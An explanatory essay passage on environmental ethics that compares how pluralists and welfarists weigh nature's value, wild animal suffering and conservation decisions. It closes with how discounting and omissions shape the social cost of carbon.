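A pluralist who gave people strict priority would be using a lexical ordering, named after the way a dictionary sorts words. The second letter matters only between words that begin with the same letter, and likewise nature's value would matter only between options that were equally good for people. It could decide, for example, which of two equally convenient routes a road should take. But almost every real choice affects somebody's welfare, so nature's value would seldom decide anything, and Newman is right about pluralists of this strict kind.

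O'Neill, Holland and Light describe a more moderate ordering, in which people refuse to trade away environmental goods once everybody has reached some minimum level of welfare. Under this rule, the community in the reserve could keep hunting for food, but a company could not clear the same land for a golf course. The human interests that give way are those of people who already have enough, which answers Newman's question.

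But the rule is hard to believe near the minimum. A family just above it would have to give up any further gain, however large, if that gain meant losing one small pond. Perhaps people who talk this way just give nature a very high weight. Economists who asked people to value woodland found that some refused to consider any trade between the environment and income, but this doesn't show that they give nature unlimited weight.

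How pluralists weigh nature against welfare depends largely on what they take intrinsic value to be. Woodhouse describes two traditions. Kant thought that rational beings have a dignity above any price, which limits what others may do to them. Moore thought that we should bring about as much intrinsic value as possible. If a forest had Kant's kind of value, a conflict with a community that also had it would be a serious problem, since two absolute claims cannot both prevail. For a pluralist who follows Moore, managers need to ask how much each side stands to lose. Newman concedes that even the intrinsic value of a human being doesn't automatically override everything else.

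### Comparing without a common unit

Some philosophers deny that pluralists need a general rule. John Stuart Mill argued that they do, because if there were several ultimate standards, one might approve of an act that another condemned, and only a more general principle could settle the conflict. O'Neill, Holland and Light think this argument contains a logical mistake. Even if every conflict between values can be resolved in some way, it does not follow that one rule resolves them all, just as the fact that everybody has a parent does not mean that one person is the parent of everybody. The managers of the reserve could have good reasons to let the community hunt, and different reasons to refuse a mine, without having a formula that covers both.

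Brennan makes a similar point, citing Bernard Williams, who saw no basis for assuming that we can rationally weigh two considerations only by measuring both against a third. Brennan cannot say whether Schumann's *Études Symphoniques* are preferable to Chopin's *Préludes*, although both are Romantic piano music and should be easy to compare. This isn't because Brennan likes them equally, since someone who did would choose the Schumann as soon as its tickets became slightly cheaper, while someone in Brennan's position might remain undecided.

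We can sometimes compare values that have no common unit, just as a spectator without a stopwatch can see who won a sprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls values incommensurable only when we cannot rank them, but some writers use the word when we can rank them without being able to say precisely how far apart they are. If the managers can rank their options, they have the guidance that Newman asks for. If the forest and the community are more like the Schumann and the Chopin, neither choice would be a mistake, and the comparison would not tell managers which to choose. Brennan admits that pluralism makes life harder for policymakers and offers them mostly negative advice, above all to distrust methods that reduce every consideration to a single measure.

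Helping one part of nature can also harm another. O'Neill, Holland and Light give the example of British forests. Planting more native trees increases the variety of trees but harms red squirrels, which compete better with grey squirrels in conifer plantations, and goshawks, which do well among spruce. Foresters, botanists, timber companies and local people usually settle such questions by arguing about them. O'Neill, Holland and Light acknowledge that the strongest party may win whether or not it has the best reasons, that some of those affected may be absent, and that the money might have done more good if spent on a school.

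Economists hope to do better by expressing everything in money. Brennan reports that researchers from the University of Wyoming showed people photographs of clear and hazy views and asked how much they would add to their electricity bills to keep the better one. In such surveys, many people refuse to answer or name sums they could never pay. In a much older story, told by Herodotus, Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what payment they would accept to eat their dead fathers, and asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what they would accept to burn them. Both groups were horrified. O'Neill, Holland and Light take the story to show that refusing to name a price can be a way of being committed to something.

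A person who refuses to put a price on something can still choose between it and other things. A family that would never sell a grandfather's grave might agree to move it to make room for a hospital. Refusing to name a price also isn't evidence for value pluralism. In *Plural Values and Environmental Valuation*, Beckerman and Pasek (1997) reject the claim that nature has a unique intrinsic value, but hold that people's reasons for preserving it often differ in kind from their reasons for buying ordinary goods.

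Callicott tried to give pluralists a rule. Duties to closer communities, such as our families and fellow citizens, come first unless a wider community has a stronger interest at stake. He applied this rule to the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, where logging threatened the northern spotted owl. He gave the forest priority because the forest community faced destruction, while the loggers faced only losses of income and lifestyle, for which they could find substitutes.

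Carter objects that the owls could die out because they stop breeding, without any of them dying early. He adds that the loggers would also lose a community, one much closer to them than the forest. Either side could therefore appeal to Callicott's rule. Such a rule is little help unless it also includes a way to judge how strong each interest is.

### Carter's curves

Carter's own proposal uses the indifference curve from economics, which joins the combinations of goods that a person finds equally satisfying. Carter imagines a diner with three potatoes and no grapes. She might exchange one potato for five grapes, demand twenty for the second, and refuse any number for the third, because she doesn't want a meal of only dessert. Carter thinks that people's judgements about nature often have this shape. Many environmentalists believe that some losses of natural ecosystems are too great for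 any human gain to make up for, and many of them also believe that no gain for ecosystems could make up for the greatest human losses.

Carter's full scheme has at least four scales, for the values that concern humans, sentient animals, all living things, and species or ecosystems. Every possible outcome has a position on each scale. Outcomes that are equally good overall form a surface, and the right choice is the possible outcome on the highest surface.

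In an invented example with only two values, a region has 100 parcels of land, each either farmed or wild. A planner scores each plan by multiplying the number of farmed parcels by the number of wild ones. Fifty of each scores 2,500, sixty farmed and forty wild scores 2,400, and a region with no farms or no wild land scores zero. The best plan is fifty of each, and the planner avoids the contradiction Attfield feared, of having to call it both right and wrong.

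A second planner, who cares more about farming, multiplies by the number of farmed parcels twice. Her best plan is 67 farmed parcels and 33 wild. Both planners get an exact answer, which disproves the common belief that pluralists never can. Newman asked pluralists for weights. Carter shows that such weights are possible and can change with circumstances, but not which planner's formula is correct. The best outcome depends on the values people hold and the exchanges they would accept.

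### Welfarists need weights too

Suppose the managers ban hunting to spare the monkeys rather than to protect the forest. If the community's interests always take priority, the monkeys' pain never changes a decision. If they sometimes don't, a sentientist has to say how much pain outweighs how much loss to a way of life, and that requires a weight for a monkey's welfare relative to a person's. Scientists and philosophers have proposed several such weights, some based on neuron counts, and they disagree widely.

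Welfarists can answer that this is a problem of measurement. How much a wound hurts a monkey is a fact about the monkey, however hard it is to discover, whereas nobody expects to discover how many units of pain a forest is worth. That difference is real, but people who agree about all the facts can still disagree about how much suffering weighs against happiness. Singer complained to Marris that biodiversity cannot be compared with suffering. Many people would say the same of happiness and suffering, yet most welfarists compare those two anyway. Welfarists therefore also rely on a contested weight, though pluralists need one more.

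### What the wetland itself is worth

With suffering counted double, draining the wetland is a gain of 60 units a year, because its animals have 100 units of happiness and 80 of suffering. If the wetland also has value of its own, draining it becomes a loss once that value exceeds 60 units a year. When suffering has a weight of *w*, draining is a loss if the wetland's own value exceeds 80*w* − 100 units a year. With a weight of 1.25 or less, any positive value is enough. With a weight of three, the value must exceed 140 units.

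These units express how much welfare a pluralist would trade for the wetland and do not imply that the wetland feels anything. If she values it at more than 60 units, she thinks it worth keeping even though, by her own count, its animals' lives contain more bad than good. The frogs suffer for the sake of something that does not benefit them. If she finds this unacceptable, she values the wetland at less than 60 units. If she gives extreme suffering absolute priority and the wetland contains some, no number of units can justify keeping it.

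So far the wetland's value hasn't depended on how many others like it remain. Carter's potatoes suggest that it should, and so does the Cape Barren goose, whose breeding pairs mattered more when there were few of them. Suppose that suffering still counts double, that a region has several similar wetlands, each with the same animals, and that losing one of them when *n* are left is a loss of 600/*n* units a year.

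| Wetlands left | Nature's value lost by draining one | Gain from the animals' balance | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 60 | gain of 54 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | gain of 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | none |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | loss of 60 |
| 1 | 600 | 60 | loss of 540 |

A government that followed these figures would drain wetlands until ten were left. The wetlands all have the same plants, frogs and suffering, but draining the hundredth is an improvement and draining any of the last nine makes things worse. A welfarist would give the same verdict on all of them, provided that losing them affected no other people or animals.

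How many wetlands the government drains also depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. If suffering counts three times as much, the government keeps four wetlands, and if only suffering counts, it keeps seven. If happiness and suffering count equally, it drains none, because draining each wetland causes a loss of 20 units even before nature's own value is counted.

The 600 is invented, and a pluralist who chose 1,200 would keep twenty wetlands instead of ten. Newman's remark about rarity holds here, since scarcity would make no difference if the figure were zero. A pluralist would also have to decide which wetlands to count, as there might be ten in the county and ten thousand on the continent. If one of them has a species of rush that grows nowhere else, it is the last of its kind in that respect, however many other wetlands there are.

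The case of Newman's reserve changes when the managers compare how much each side would lose. Families who hunt and clear small plots do little damage to a large forest, but the ban takes away most of what holds their community together. A pluralist who weighs values as Carter does therefore has strong reason to lift the ban, unless hardly any such forest remains or the hunting is wiping out a species. If a company wanted to clear the whole forest for pasture, this pluralist would have strong reason to refuse permission.

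The ecologists who met in Chile do not offer such weights. They ask colleagues to respect the rights and customs of local communities, and advise policymakers to look for shared values in a conflict. In *Strengthening responsibilities to face global crises* (2026), Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues present the Statement as a working document for professional societies to adapt, and note that doctors, nurses and engineers have found ways to balance conflicting principles.

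Newman is right that an official who cites intrinsic value as if it settled the matter has left out most of the argument. In many cases the official could complete it by finding out how much forest is left and how much the hunting removes. But if the forest is nearly the last of its kind and the people who want to clear it are poor, the verdict may depend on a number like the invented 600. Two pluralists who agree on every fact could then choose differently, and neither Carter's curves nor Callicott's rule would show which was mistaken.

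## Wild animals: where the accounts conflict

The verdicts on draining the hypothetical wetland depended on made-up figures for its animals' happiness and suffering, which nobody has measured in a real wetland. Many philosophers who write about wild animals nevertheless believe that suffering exceeds happiness in nature as a whole. If they are right, sentientist welfarists will often have reason to want less wild nature, and pluralists will have to accept a great deal of suffering to preserve the forests and species they value.

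### Two survivors from every pair

The belief rests mainly on how animals reproduce. In a population of stable size, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed, however many they produce. A starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000 in a brood, and a common scallop about two million in one spawning. Nearly all young bullfrogs and scallops therefore die before they can breed. Biologists call species that produce many young and care little for each one r-selected, and species that produce few and look after them K-selected.

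In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) proposed a new science of how well animals' lives go. He thought that an animal that finds enough food and gets to mate probably has a good life. But for each such animal, dozens or thousands starve or are killed by predators, and he found it "difficult to imagine a positive welfare for such a life". In one of his examples, each adult has ten young, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth 2 units and a life that ends early is worth −1, the family's total is 6 − 7 = −1. With five young and two survivors, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1, but natural selection could still favour the larger family because it leaves more descendants. The negative total depends on the value of −1, which Ng chose for illustration. If a short life were worth −0.5, the family of ten would have a total of +2.5.

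The philosopher Oscar Horta has made early death the centre of the case that suffering prevails in nature. He holds that animals that die young have little or no happiness to set against a painful death, and that there are so many of them that their suffering exceeds everyone else's happiness. Some steps of this argument have much better support than others:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
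| In a stable population, two young per pair live to breed | Arithmetic |
| Most animals come from species with very many young | Counts of eggs and litters |
| So most animals die before breeding | Follows from the first two steps |
| They can feel when they die | Little evidence for most larvae and hatchlings |
| Their deaths hurt more than their short lives pleased them | Assumption |
| Their suffering outweighs the survivors' happiness | Assumption |

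Moen (2016), in *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, avoids the question of whether larvae can feel by considering only birds and mammals. Brian Tomasik estimates that 60 to 200 billion wild birds and 100 to 1,000 billion wild mammals are alive at any time, compared with about 25 billion farm animals. Moen thinks predators cause only a small part of their suffering, because starvation, disease, parasites and cold kill more slowly. But birds and mammals have far fewer young than frogs or scallops, so their early deaths do not outnumber adult lives by thousands to one. The argument from numbers is therefore weaker for birds and mammals, although the evidence that they can feel is stronger.

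### Ng's model and its correction

Ng also argued that because feelings use energy, natural selection should favour animals that get the strongest motivation for the least energy. Motivation comes from the gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels. Each further unit of energy adds less feeling than the one before, so a mixture of pleasure and pain creates the same gap with less energy than either alone. Ng assumed that pleasure and pain use about the same amount of energy, and concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment. He called this the Buddhist Premise and admitted that it was controversial.

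Twenty-four years later, Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, reported an error in the model, and the corrected version does not settle whether suffering or enjoyment prevails. In their illustration, *n* animals fail to breed for every one that succeeds, and *b* is how much feeling an average animal's energy budget can support. The successful animal's enjoyment is ln[(*b* + 1)(*n* + 1)/2]. Each failing animal's suffering is smaller than this by ln *n*, because motivating animals through pain takes a lot of energy when most of them fail.

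With nine failures for each success, whether enjoyment exceeds suffering depends on *b*. If *b* = 1, the successful animal has 2.30 units of enjoyment and the nine others suffer 0.11 units each, or 0.95 in total, so enjoyment is greater. If *b* = 3, the successful animal has 3.00 units of enjoyment and the others suffer 0.80 each, or 7.2 in total, so suffering is greater. Nobody knows the right value of *b* for a frog or a mouse, or whether these formulas describe real animals.

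In *How much do wild animals suffer*, a blog post about the correction, Freitas-Groff (2019) notes that many writings on wild animals cite Ng's paper, often alongside other sources that also rely on it. A reader could easily mistake one flawed proof for several independent ones. Freitas-Groff adds that the correction does not show that enjoyment prevails. The correction also does not undermine Horta's argument, since the number of animals that die young does not depend on the model.

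### Short lives and long ones

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) question the later steps of Horta's argument. Newly hatched animals may be barely conscious because their brains and sense organs are undeveloped. If survival at that age is mostly luck, an animal gains little from a capacity to suffer that uses up biological resources. Predators often kill very young animals quickly, and an animal that dies at three weeks may already have had many good meals and hours of rest.

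Browning and Veit's most important point is that most lives can be bad without suffering outweighing happiness overall, because the survivors live so much longer. They take Horta's example of a cod that lays two million eggs, and suppose that a tenth of them hatch, that each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's sentience, and that it suffers for ten seconds as it dies. That makes 200,000 seconds of full suffering, or about 2.3 days. The two survivors live for 16 years each. If the hatchlings' suffering has an intensity of 100 and the adults' happiness averages only 0.1, multiplying intensity by days gives 231 for suffering and 1,168 for happiness. Browning and Veit say that pleasure outweighs suffering more than eight times over, but their figures give a ratio of about five.

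Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If each hatchling suffers for a minute, the total is 1,389, which exceeds the adults' happiness. If the cod lays two million eggs in each of ten seasons, the total is 2,315. Horta had treated the tenth as the chance that hatchlings are sentient, not as their degree of sentience. On that reading, there is a 90% chance that they suffer nothing and a 10% chance that their suffering is twice the adults' happiness. Anyone who gives suffering more than five times the weight of happiness would also reject Browning and Veit's conclusion. On the threshold view, no amount of mild adult contentment could make up for the hatchlings' agony, if they feel it.

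Browning and Veit argue that writers on wild animal suffering list the pains of adult animals and leave out most of the pleasures. Hunger is unpleasant, but eating is pleasant, and so are warmth after cold, play, mating and exploring. They also suggest that merely being alive may feel mildly good. That is speculation, but some of their other claims have experimental support. Rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids removed the effect. A gazelle in a lion's jaws may therefore feel less pain than we imagine. Even if it feels the full pain, an attack usually lasts minutes, and most of the gazelle's life consists of ordinary days.

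Browning and Veit also doubt that prey animals live in constant fear, partly because chronic stress damages the body and so should not have evolved. That argument is only moderately strong, because natural selection can preserve harmful stress if it helps animals breed. Male antechinuses, for example, are marsupials whose stress hormones kill them after one mating season. Browning and Veit acknowledge that they have not shown that wild lives are good, and they regard the question as open until scientists measure what animals feel in the wild.

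### Welfare as a limit and welfare as the goal

Conservation already harms many animals. Its activities include moving, confining and killing large numbers of them, according to *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* (Beausoleil, 2020). The paper also cites a survey in which three-quarters of respondents with an interest in conservation agreed that people must treat wild animals with concern for their welfare.

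Compassionate conservationists want their profession to act on this concern. Some ask only for less painful methods, such as quick-killing traps instead of slow poisons, while others reject killing for conservation altogether. Sandler and Palmer compare welfare's role here to that of informed consent in medical research. Researchers must get patients' consent, but consent is not the purpose of the research. Likewise, compassionate conservationists still aim to protect species and ecosystems, but welfare limits how they may do so.

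Compassionate conservationists believe that we have duties not to harm wild animals. Supporters of the newer movement against wild animal suffering believe that we also have duties to help these animals. They want to reduce suffering whatever its cause, including hunger, parasites and predators, and to make this, rather than biodiversity, the goal of managing ecosystems.

One argument for a duty to help wild animals starts with a hiker who finds an injured stranger and ought to help, although the hiker did not cause the injury. Sandler and Palmer report that supporters then ask about a tortoise stuck on its back, which will suffer and die if left there and is even easier to help. Moen adds that a rock hurts as much when an avalanche throws it as when a person does, so the natural origin of suffering does not make it less bad. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues instead from justice. People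 now control every habitat on Earth, and she thinks a just society would give each sentient animal a decent chance to flourish. Her long-term aim is "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just".

For now, supporters propose modest measures such as vaccination, fertility control and rescue after storms. Some hope that biotechnology will one day turn predators into plant-eaters and make fast-breeding species have fewer young, an idea they call paradise engineering. Critics reply that people owe more to their pets than to wild animals, just as they owe more to their families than to strangers, or that wild animals form sovereign communities that outsiders have no right to reorganise. Others think it arrogant for a small group of mostly rich people to redesign the lives of other creatures. Sandler and Palmer also doubt that an engineered paradise could still work as an ecosystem, since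 it would have to keep many animals apart, like a large zoo. These objections apply mainly to the distant plans, and few of them count against righting the tortoise.

### Was the loss of wild vertebrates a good thing?

Sandler and Palmer, who do not take sides, describe an objection that arises from combining three claims: wild animals have bad lives, nobody can improve those lives, and animal welfare takes priority over every other value in nature. Together, these claims seem to imply that the fewer sentient wild animals there are, the better. The massive decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then look like moral progress, which most people find absurd.

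Some welfarists accept the implication. Browning and Veit cite Tomasik for the view that clearing land can improve welfare, and report that other philosophers have called this reasoning "the logic of the logger". People who accept it can say that most of the lives prevented would have been those of young animals that starved, not the healthy adults we picture. But to welcome the decline in vertebrates over the last 50 years, they must also claim that total suffering fell. Sebo, in *Wild animal ethics*, points out that when one population shrinks, another may grow in its place. If rats and insects replaced large mammals, and insects can feel, suffering could have risen while vertebrates declined.

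Other welfarists deny that most wild lives are bad. If Browning and Veit's optimism is correct, the depletion destroyed a great deal of happiness, and sentientists can condemn it as firmly as pluralists do. A strict negative utilitarian cannot use this reply, because even a good life contains some suffering.

The most common reply is that we know too little to predict the side effects of intervening. Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), agree that suffering always gives us a reason to prevent it. But they argue that ecosystems are so complex that we have no reason to expect large interventions to reduce suffering rather than increase it. After discussing two gene-editing proposals, they conclude that anyone who wants to intervene first needs models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystem function and animal welfare. Browning and Veit agree that caution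 is needed but consider it too pessimistic to rule out all intervention, especially on a small scale.

Uncertainty about the consequences is a stronger argument against redesigning an ecosystem than against removing one. Nobody can predict what would happen to a savannah if its lions were altered to eat grass, but a car park will certainly contain fewer animals than the meadow it replaced. Someone who believes that wild animals' lives are bad could therefore accept everything Delon and Purves say and still want to pave the meadow. She would have to consider less certain effects elsewhere, such as whether the displaced animals would move to neighbouring land or whether clearing would favour fast-breeding species. Sebo adds that killing animals for the greater good may make people less compassionate, with worse results in the long run. These are good practical reasons for restraint, but none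 of them shows that an empty world would be worse than a wild one in which suffering prevails.

People who deny that welfare takes priority have two other replies. Pluralists can say that the lost populations and species had value in themselves, which may outweigh the suffering in those animals' lives. Defenders of rights can say that people wronged the animals they killed, whatever the effect on total suffering. Both replies avoid the absurd conclusion without assuming that animals' lives are good overall, but each depends on a judgement that a committed welfarist does not share.

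### Four conservation decisions

The same disagreements affect decisions that governments face. The table gives each account's most likely verdict, or the fact on which that verdict most depends.

| Decision | Human-only welfarists | Sentientist welfarists | People with suffering-focused views | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing back wolves | Visitors' enjoyment against ranchers' losses | How the prey would otherwise die, and when | For, if the prey would otherwise starve | Usually for |
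| Killing invasive predators | How much people value the native species | Whether the native animals gain good lives | Whether more prey means more early deaths | Usually for |
| Eradicating the screwworm | For | For, unless its hosts multiply and starve | For, with the same exception | For, but the species is a loss |
| Rewilding farmland | Value of the food against other benefits | Whether wild lives are good | Often against | For |

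**Wolves.** According to Treich's figures, a wolf in Yellowstone kills about 20 elk a year, so ten wolves kill 200. Those elk would otherwise have died of something else. Suppose they would all have starved, that starvation takes two weeks, and that a wolf attack takes 15 minutes. The attacks then cause 50 hours of dying a year, whereas starvation would cause 67,200. The wolves would bring worse deaths only if an hour of attack were more than 1,300 times as bad as an hour of starvation. This comparison leaves out the wounded elk that escape, whatever fear the others feel, and the good years that a healthy elk loses. Those lost years matter to an ordinary utilitarian but not to a strict negative one. So if wolves kill many healthy animals, someone who counts only suffering may welcome them more readily than someone who also counts happiness.

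In *Conservation Strategies in a Changing Climate*, Palmer (2018) reports a similar argument about hunting by the philosopher Gary Varner. Where there are too few predators, deer multiply until they damage their habitat and begin to starve. Shooting some of them in the right season can then be better for both the deer as a whole and the ecosystem. Sentientists can support this, but animal rights theorists usually cannot, because they think each animal's rights limit what people may do for the general good. Most of them would not object to a wolf killing the same deer, because a wolf is not a moral agent and cannot violate rights.

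**Invasive predators.** Australia has between 2.1 and 6.3 million feral cats, and in 2015 its government announced a plan to kill two million of them by 2020. The preferred method was a poison called 1080, which many native animals can tolerate because some native plants contain it. The poison appears to cause cats several hours of serious suffering. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy says that each cat kills 5 to 30 native animals a day. The Invasive Species Council, which campaigns against introduced species, therefore argues that poisoning cats could reduce suffering overall. Palmer finds this plausible, though she notes that other cats might replace the dead ones.

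The council's argument also leaves out the fact that a bandicoot that escapes a cat will still die one day, perhaps more slowly. If its extra life is good, the poisoning benefits individual native animals as well as their species. If Horta is right and more adults mean many more young that die miserably, the cats may have been reducing suffering. Sentientists therefore cannot judge the policy just by counting the prey that cats kill. Pluralists must still count the cats' suffering, but their decision is easier because the cats threaten bilbies, numbats and other species found nowhere else. Animal rights theorists will object to the poisoning whatever its effects.

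Welfarists of every kind have reason to want the New World screwworm gone, since this fly's maggots eat living animals, including livestock. Sandler and Palmer give it as an example of a parasite that utilitarians think we ought to eliminate, if this does not cause more suffering elsewhere. That condition matters because parasites can limit the numbers of their hosts, and a deer that avoids screwworms may starve in an overcrowded herd. Pluralists who value every species must count the extinction as a loss, but they can easily think it smaller than the suffering it prevents. They could also support clearing the fly from one continent while leaving it on another, or keeping a colony in a laboratory.

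**Rewilding.** Rewilding land means letting natural processes take over again, sometimes after bringing back lost species. In the invented example, this would turn the field of mice and birds back into wetland. With the earlier figures, that is an improvement as long as suffering counts less than 2.5 times as much as happiness. Real farmland could be much better or worse for animals than this field. Palmer notes that some sentientists now regard nature reserves as reservoirs of suffering, though she does not think this is the dominant view among them.

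Pluralists also disagree among themselves about rewilding. Those who value wildness because it is free of human control may want people to withdraw and accept whatever grows. Others count a landscape as wild if it contains the species that would have lived there without people, and may want to use fences, culls and imported animals to achieve this.

### How far the accounts agree

Norton's convergence hypothesis fits some of these cases. People who take a long and broad view of human interests have reasons to protect bilbies and forests, as do people who value nature for itself. But the hypothesis compares only those two groups, and neither needs to care how an elk dies. Even if the hypothesis is true, sentientists could still dissent from policies that both groups support.

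In 1984 the philosopher Mark Sagoff wrote that "animal liberationists cannot be environmentalists". Palmer thinks this exaggerates the conflict, because the real disagreements are often within each camp. Her example is the American pika, a small mountain relative of the rabbit that suffers from heat at about 26 °C and above. As the climate warms, conservationists could leave pikas alone, breed or genetically edit them to tolerate heat, or move them to cooler places beyond their present range. People who want to save the species should favour breeding or moving them, and so should sentientists, since future pikas would live better. Animal rights theorists are likely to oppose both because capturing pikas harms them, and people who value wildness are also likely to oppose both. People who value ecosystems may accept the breeding but worry about releasing pikas where none have lived before.

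Palmer suggests that these alliances arise because sentientists and people who want to save species both care mainly about results, whereas animal rights theorists and many lovers of wildness care how the results come about. This is a convincing answer to Sagoff, but it assumes that pikas have good lives. A sentientist who thought otherwise would see no benefit in a longer future for them. Palmer shows that animal and environmental ethics are not simply opposed, but does not settle whether more wild animals are a good thing.

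Sebo argues that utilitarians and defenders of rights can both support reducing the suffering that people cause wild animals, as long as they do it respectfully and effectively. Utilitarians want to reduce all suffering but know too little to remake nature safely. Defenders of rights usually want to leave wild animals alone, but they accept that someone who pushes another person into a pond must pull them out. As Palmer explains in *Climate Change and Wild Animals*, the two groups would still have different reasons. On a view based on justice, people owe something to the animals their emissions harm, whereas on a view based only on welfare, suffering matters equally whatever its cause. Utilitarians should therefore start with human-caused suffering only if it is easier to reduce.

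The accounts agree most on measures that prevent injuries. Sebo recommends windows that birds can see, bridges and tunnels for animals to cross roads, and vaccines against diseases that also infect people. The accounts agree less on deforestation, which Sebo also counts among the harms people do to wild animals. Someone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives can agree that bulldozing a forest hurts the possums in it and still prefer that no possums live there afterwards. Even the bridges will let more animals survive to breed, and Sebo concedes that such changes can have unpredictable long-term effects.

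## What the price of a tonne of carbon counts

Many governments and companies use the social cost of carbon to compare what climate policies cost with the harm they prevent. It is the present money value of the future harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If the figure is $200, a subsidy that cuts emissions for $150 a tonne is worth paying, and one that costs $250 a tonne is not. Harm that economists leave out of the figure has no effect on the choice of policy.

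### One extra tonne

Fleurbaey, Ferranna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, divide the calculation into four steps. Economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, once with the emissions they expect and once with an extra tonne, and compare the climate in every later year. Next they estimate what the difference does to harvests, health, buildings and anything else they include. They then express each year's harm in money. Finally, they convert the harm of every future year into today's money and add it up:

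social cost of carbon = *D*₁/(1 + *r*) + *D*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *D*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Here *D*₁ is the extra harm next year, *D*₂ the extra harm the year after, and so on. The discount rate, *r*, sets how much less a dollar of harm counts for each year of delay. At 1%, a dollar of harm in a hundred years counts as 37 cents today.

Suppose that an extra tonne does $4 of harm a year for 100 years, starting next year. Without discounting, the total is $400. At a discount rate of 2%, the first year's harm counts as $3.92 and the last year's as 55 cents, and the total is about $172. At 3%, the last year's harm counts as 21 cents and the total is about $126. The rate matters more when the harm comes later. If the same $4 a year began a century later, the total would be about $24 at 2% and $7 at 3%.

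In real models the harm usually grows as the world warms, so the choice of discount rate has a large effect. Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*, cite work by Kevin Rennert and colleagues in which the mean cost per tonne is $80 at a rate of 3% and $308 at 1.5%.

Economists often calculate the discount rate as *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *g* is the growth rate of people's consumption and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. The term *ηg* gives future harm less weight because the people harmed will be richer, whereas *δ* gives it less weight merely because it lies in the future. With growth of 1.9% and an *η* of 1, raising *δ* from 0.1% to 1.1% raises the discount rate from 2% to 3%. The whole $46 difference in the first example could therefore come from giving less weight to the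 welfare of people who live later.

Many philosophers think a positive *δ* discriminates against people for being born late. Others answer that a *δ* of zero would demand enormous sacrifices from people alive now. The economist William Nordhaus avoids the argument by basing the discount rate on the returns that investors earn in markets, although that choice is itself a moral one. Nicholas Stern put the cost of a tonne at $85 in 2006, and Nordhaus put it at about $8 in 2008. Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to ethical choices about discounting.

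### Human welfare in a formula

To compare outcomes, economists use a social welfare function, a formula that adds up how well people's lives go. The standard version is

*W* = the sum of *u*(*c*)/(1 + *δ*)ᵗ over every person in every period *t*.

A person's consumption, *c*, includes a money value for things such as health, and *u* converts consumption into welfare. If an extra tonne lowers *W* by *M*, and taking a dollar of consumption from people today lowers it by *m*, the social cost of carbon is *M*/*m*.

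This sum expresses human-only welfarism. Every term is the welfare of a human being, so the loss of a forest can lower *W* only by making some person worse off. Economists treat human extinction the same way. Stern set *δ* at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity will die out for reasons unrelated to the climate, which implies a chance of about 9.5% over a century. On this reasoning, as Guerriero and colleagues explain, total welfare is zero once no humans exist, whether or not anybody emitted the extra tonne.

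If humanity ended after 30 years, the cost in the first example would fall from $172 to about $90 at a 2% discount rate, however many species the warming killed afterwards. Routley's last people could burn all the coal on Earth in their final year at almost no social cost. Anyone who thinks this would be seriously wrong, even if they harmed none of their contemporaries, must think the formula leaves something out.

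Human-only welfarists also disagree about how to add up the welfare of different people. With an *η* of 1, a dollar lost by someone who lives on $2,000 a year matters as much as $20 lost by someone who lives on $40,000. Economists can account for this with equity weights. Climate change does most damage in poor countries, and Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) found in *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* that including such weights therefore more than doubles the cost on average. Yet Guerriero and colleagues found equity weights in fewer than 5% of the papers published from 2020 to 2025. Most economists assume that a dollar will matter less to people in the future because they will be richer, but don't apply the same reasoning to differences in income today.

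### What economists count and leave out

The price of a tonne of carbon is meant to cover everything that affects people, including deaths, illness and damage to natural systems, but it includes only what economists have managed to estimate.

| Effect of an extra tonne | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Harvests, energy use, flooded coasts | Counted |
| Deaths from heat | Counted in newer models, more roughly in older ones |
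| Work lost in hot weather | Often left out |
| Forests and oceans absorbing less carbon | Usually left out |
| Damage to coral reefs and fisheries | Mostly left out |
| People's wish for species to survive | Left out, or counted as almost nothing |
| Animals' own welfare | Left out |
| Nature's own value | Left out |

Some of the omissions are large even for someone who cares only about people. *The High Cost of Climate Change on Worker Productivity* (Kerlin, 2026) reports a University of California, Davis study that estimated that each tonne emitted in 2025 costs $41 in work lost to heat. The $41 is the value today of output that workers will fail to produce in future years (Nordqvist, 2026, *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*), a loss that climate models often omit.

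The three best-known models treat nature differently. In *Climate Impacts on Natural Capital*, Bastien-Olvera and Moore found that only one of them, FUND, explicitly includes the loss of wetlands and species, where they add almost nothing to the cost. PAGE combines nature with human deaths in one "non-market" figure, whose basis is hard to determine. Nordhaus's model, DICE, uses a single curve for all harm. Many of the studies behind the curve compare countries' economic output with their temperatures, so they miss anything that nobody buys or sells.

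### Recent estimates

Moore and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the median is $39, but a minority of very high estimates raises the mean to $132. They also surveyed the studies' authors and received 48 complete replies. More than four in five respondents thought the published figures were too low, mainly because researchers had used unsuitable discount rates and left out important features of the climate and the economy.

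Moore and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict a study's estimate from its assumptions, and sampled from it to match the assumptions that the experts preferred. The resulting mean, which applies the experts' judgements to the published studies, is $284 a tonne, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. This is twice the average of the experts' own best estimates, $142. The experts had guessed that the published figures averaged about $60, less than half the real mean, so they probably underestimated how much their preferred assumptions would raise the cost.

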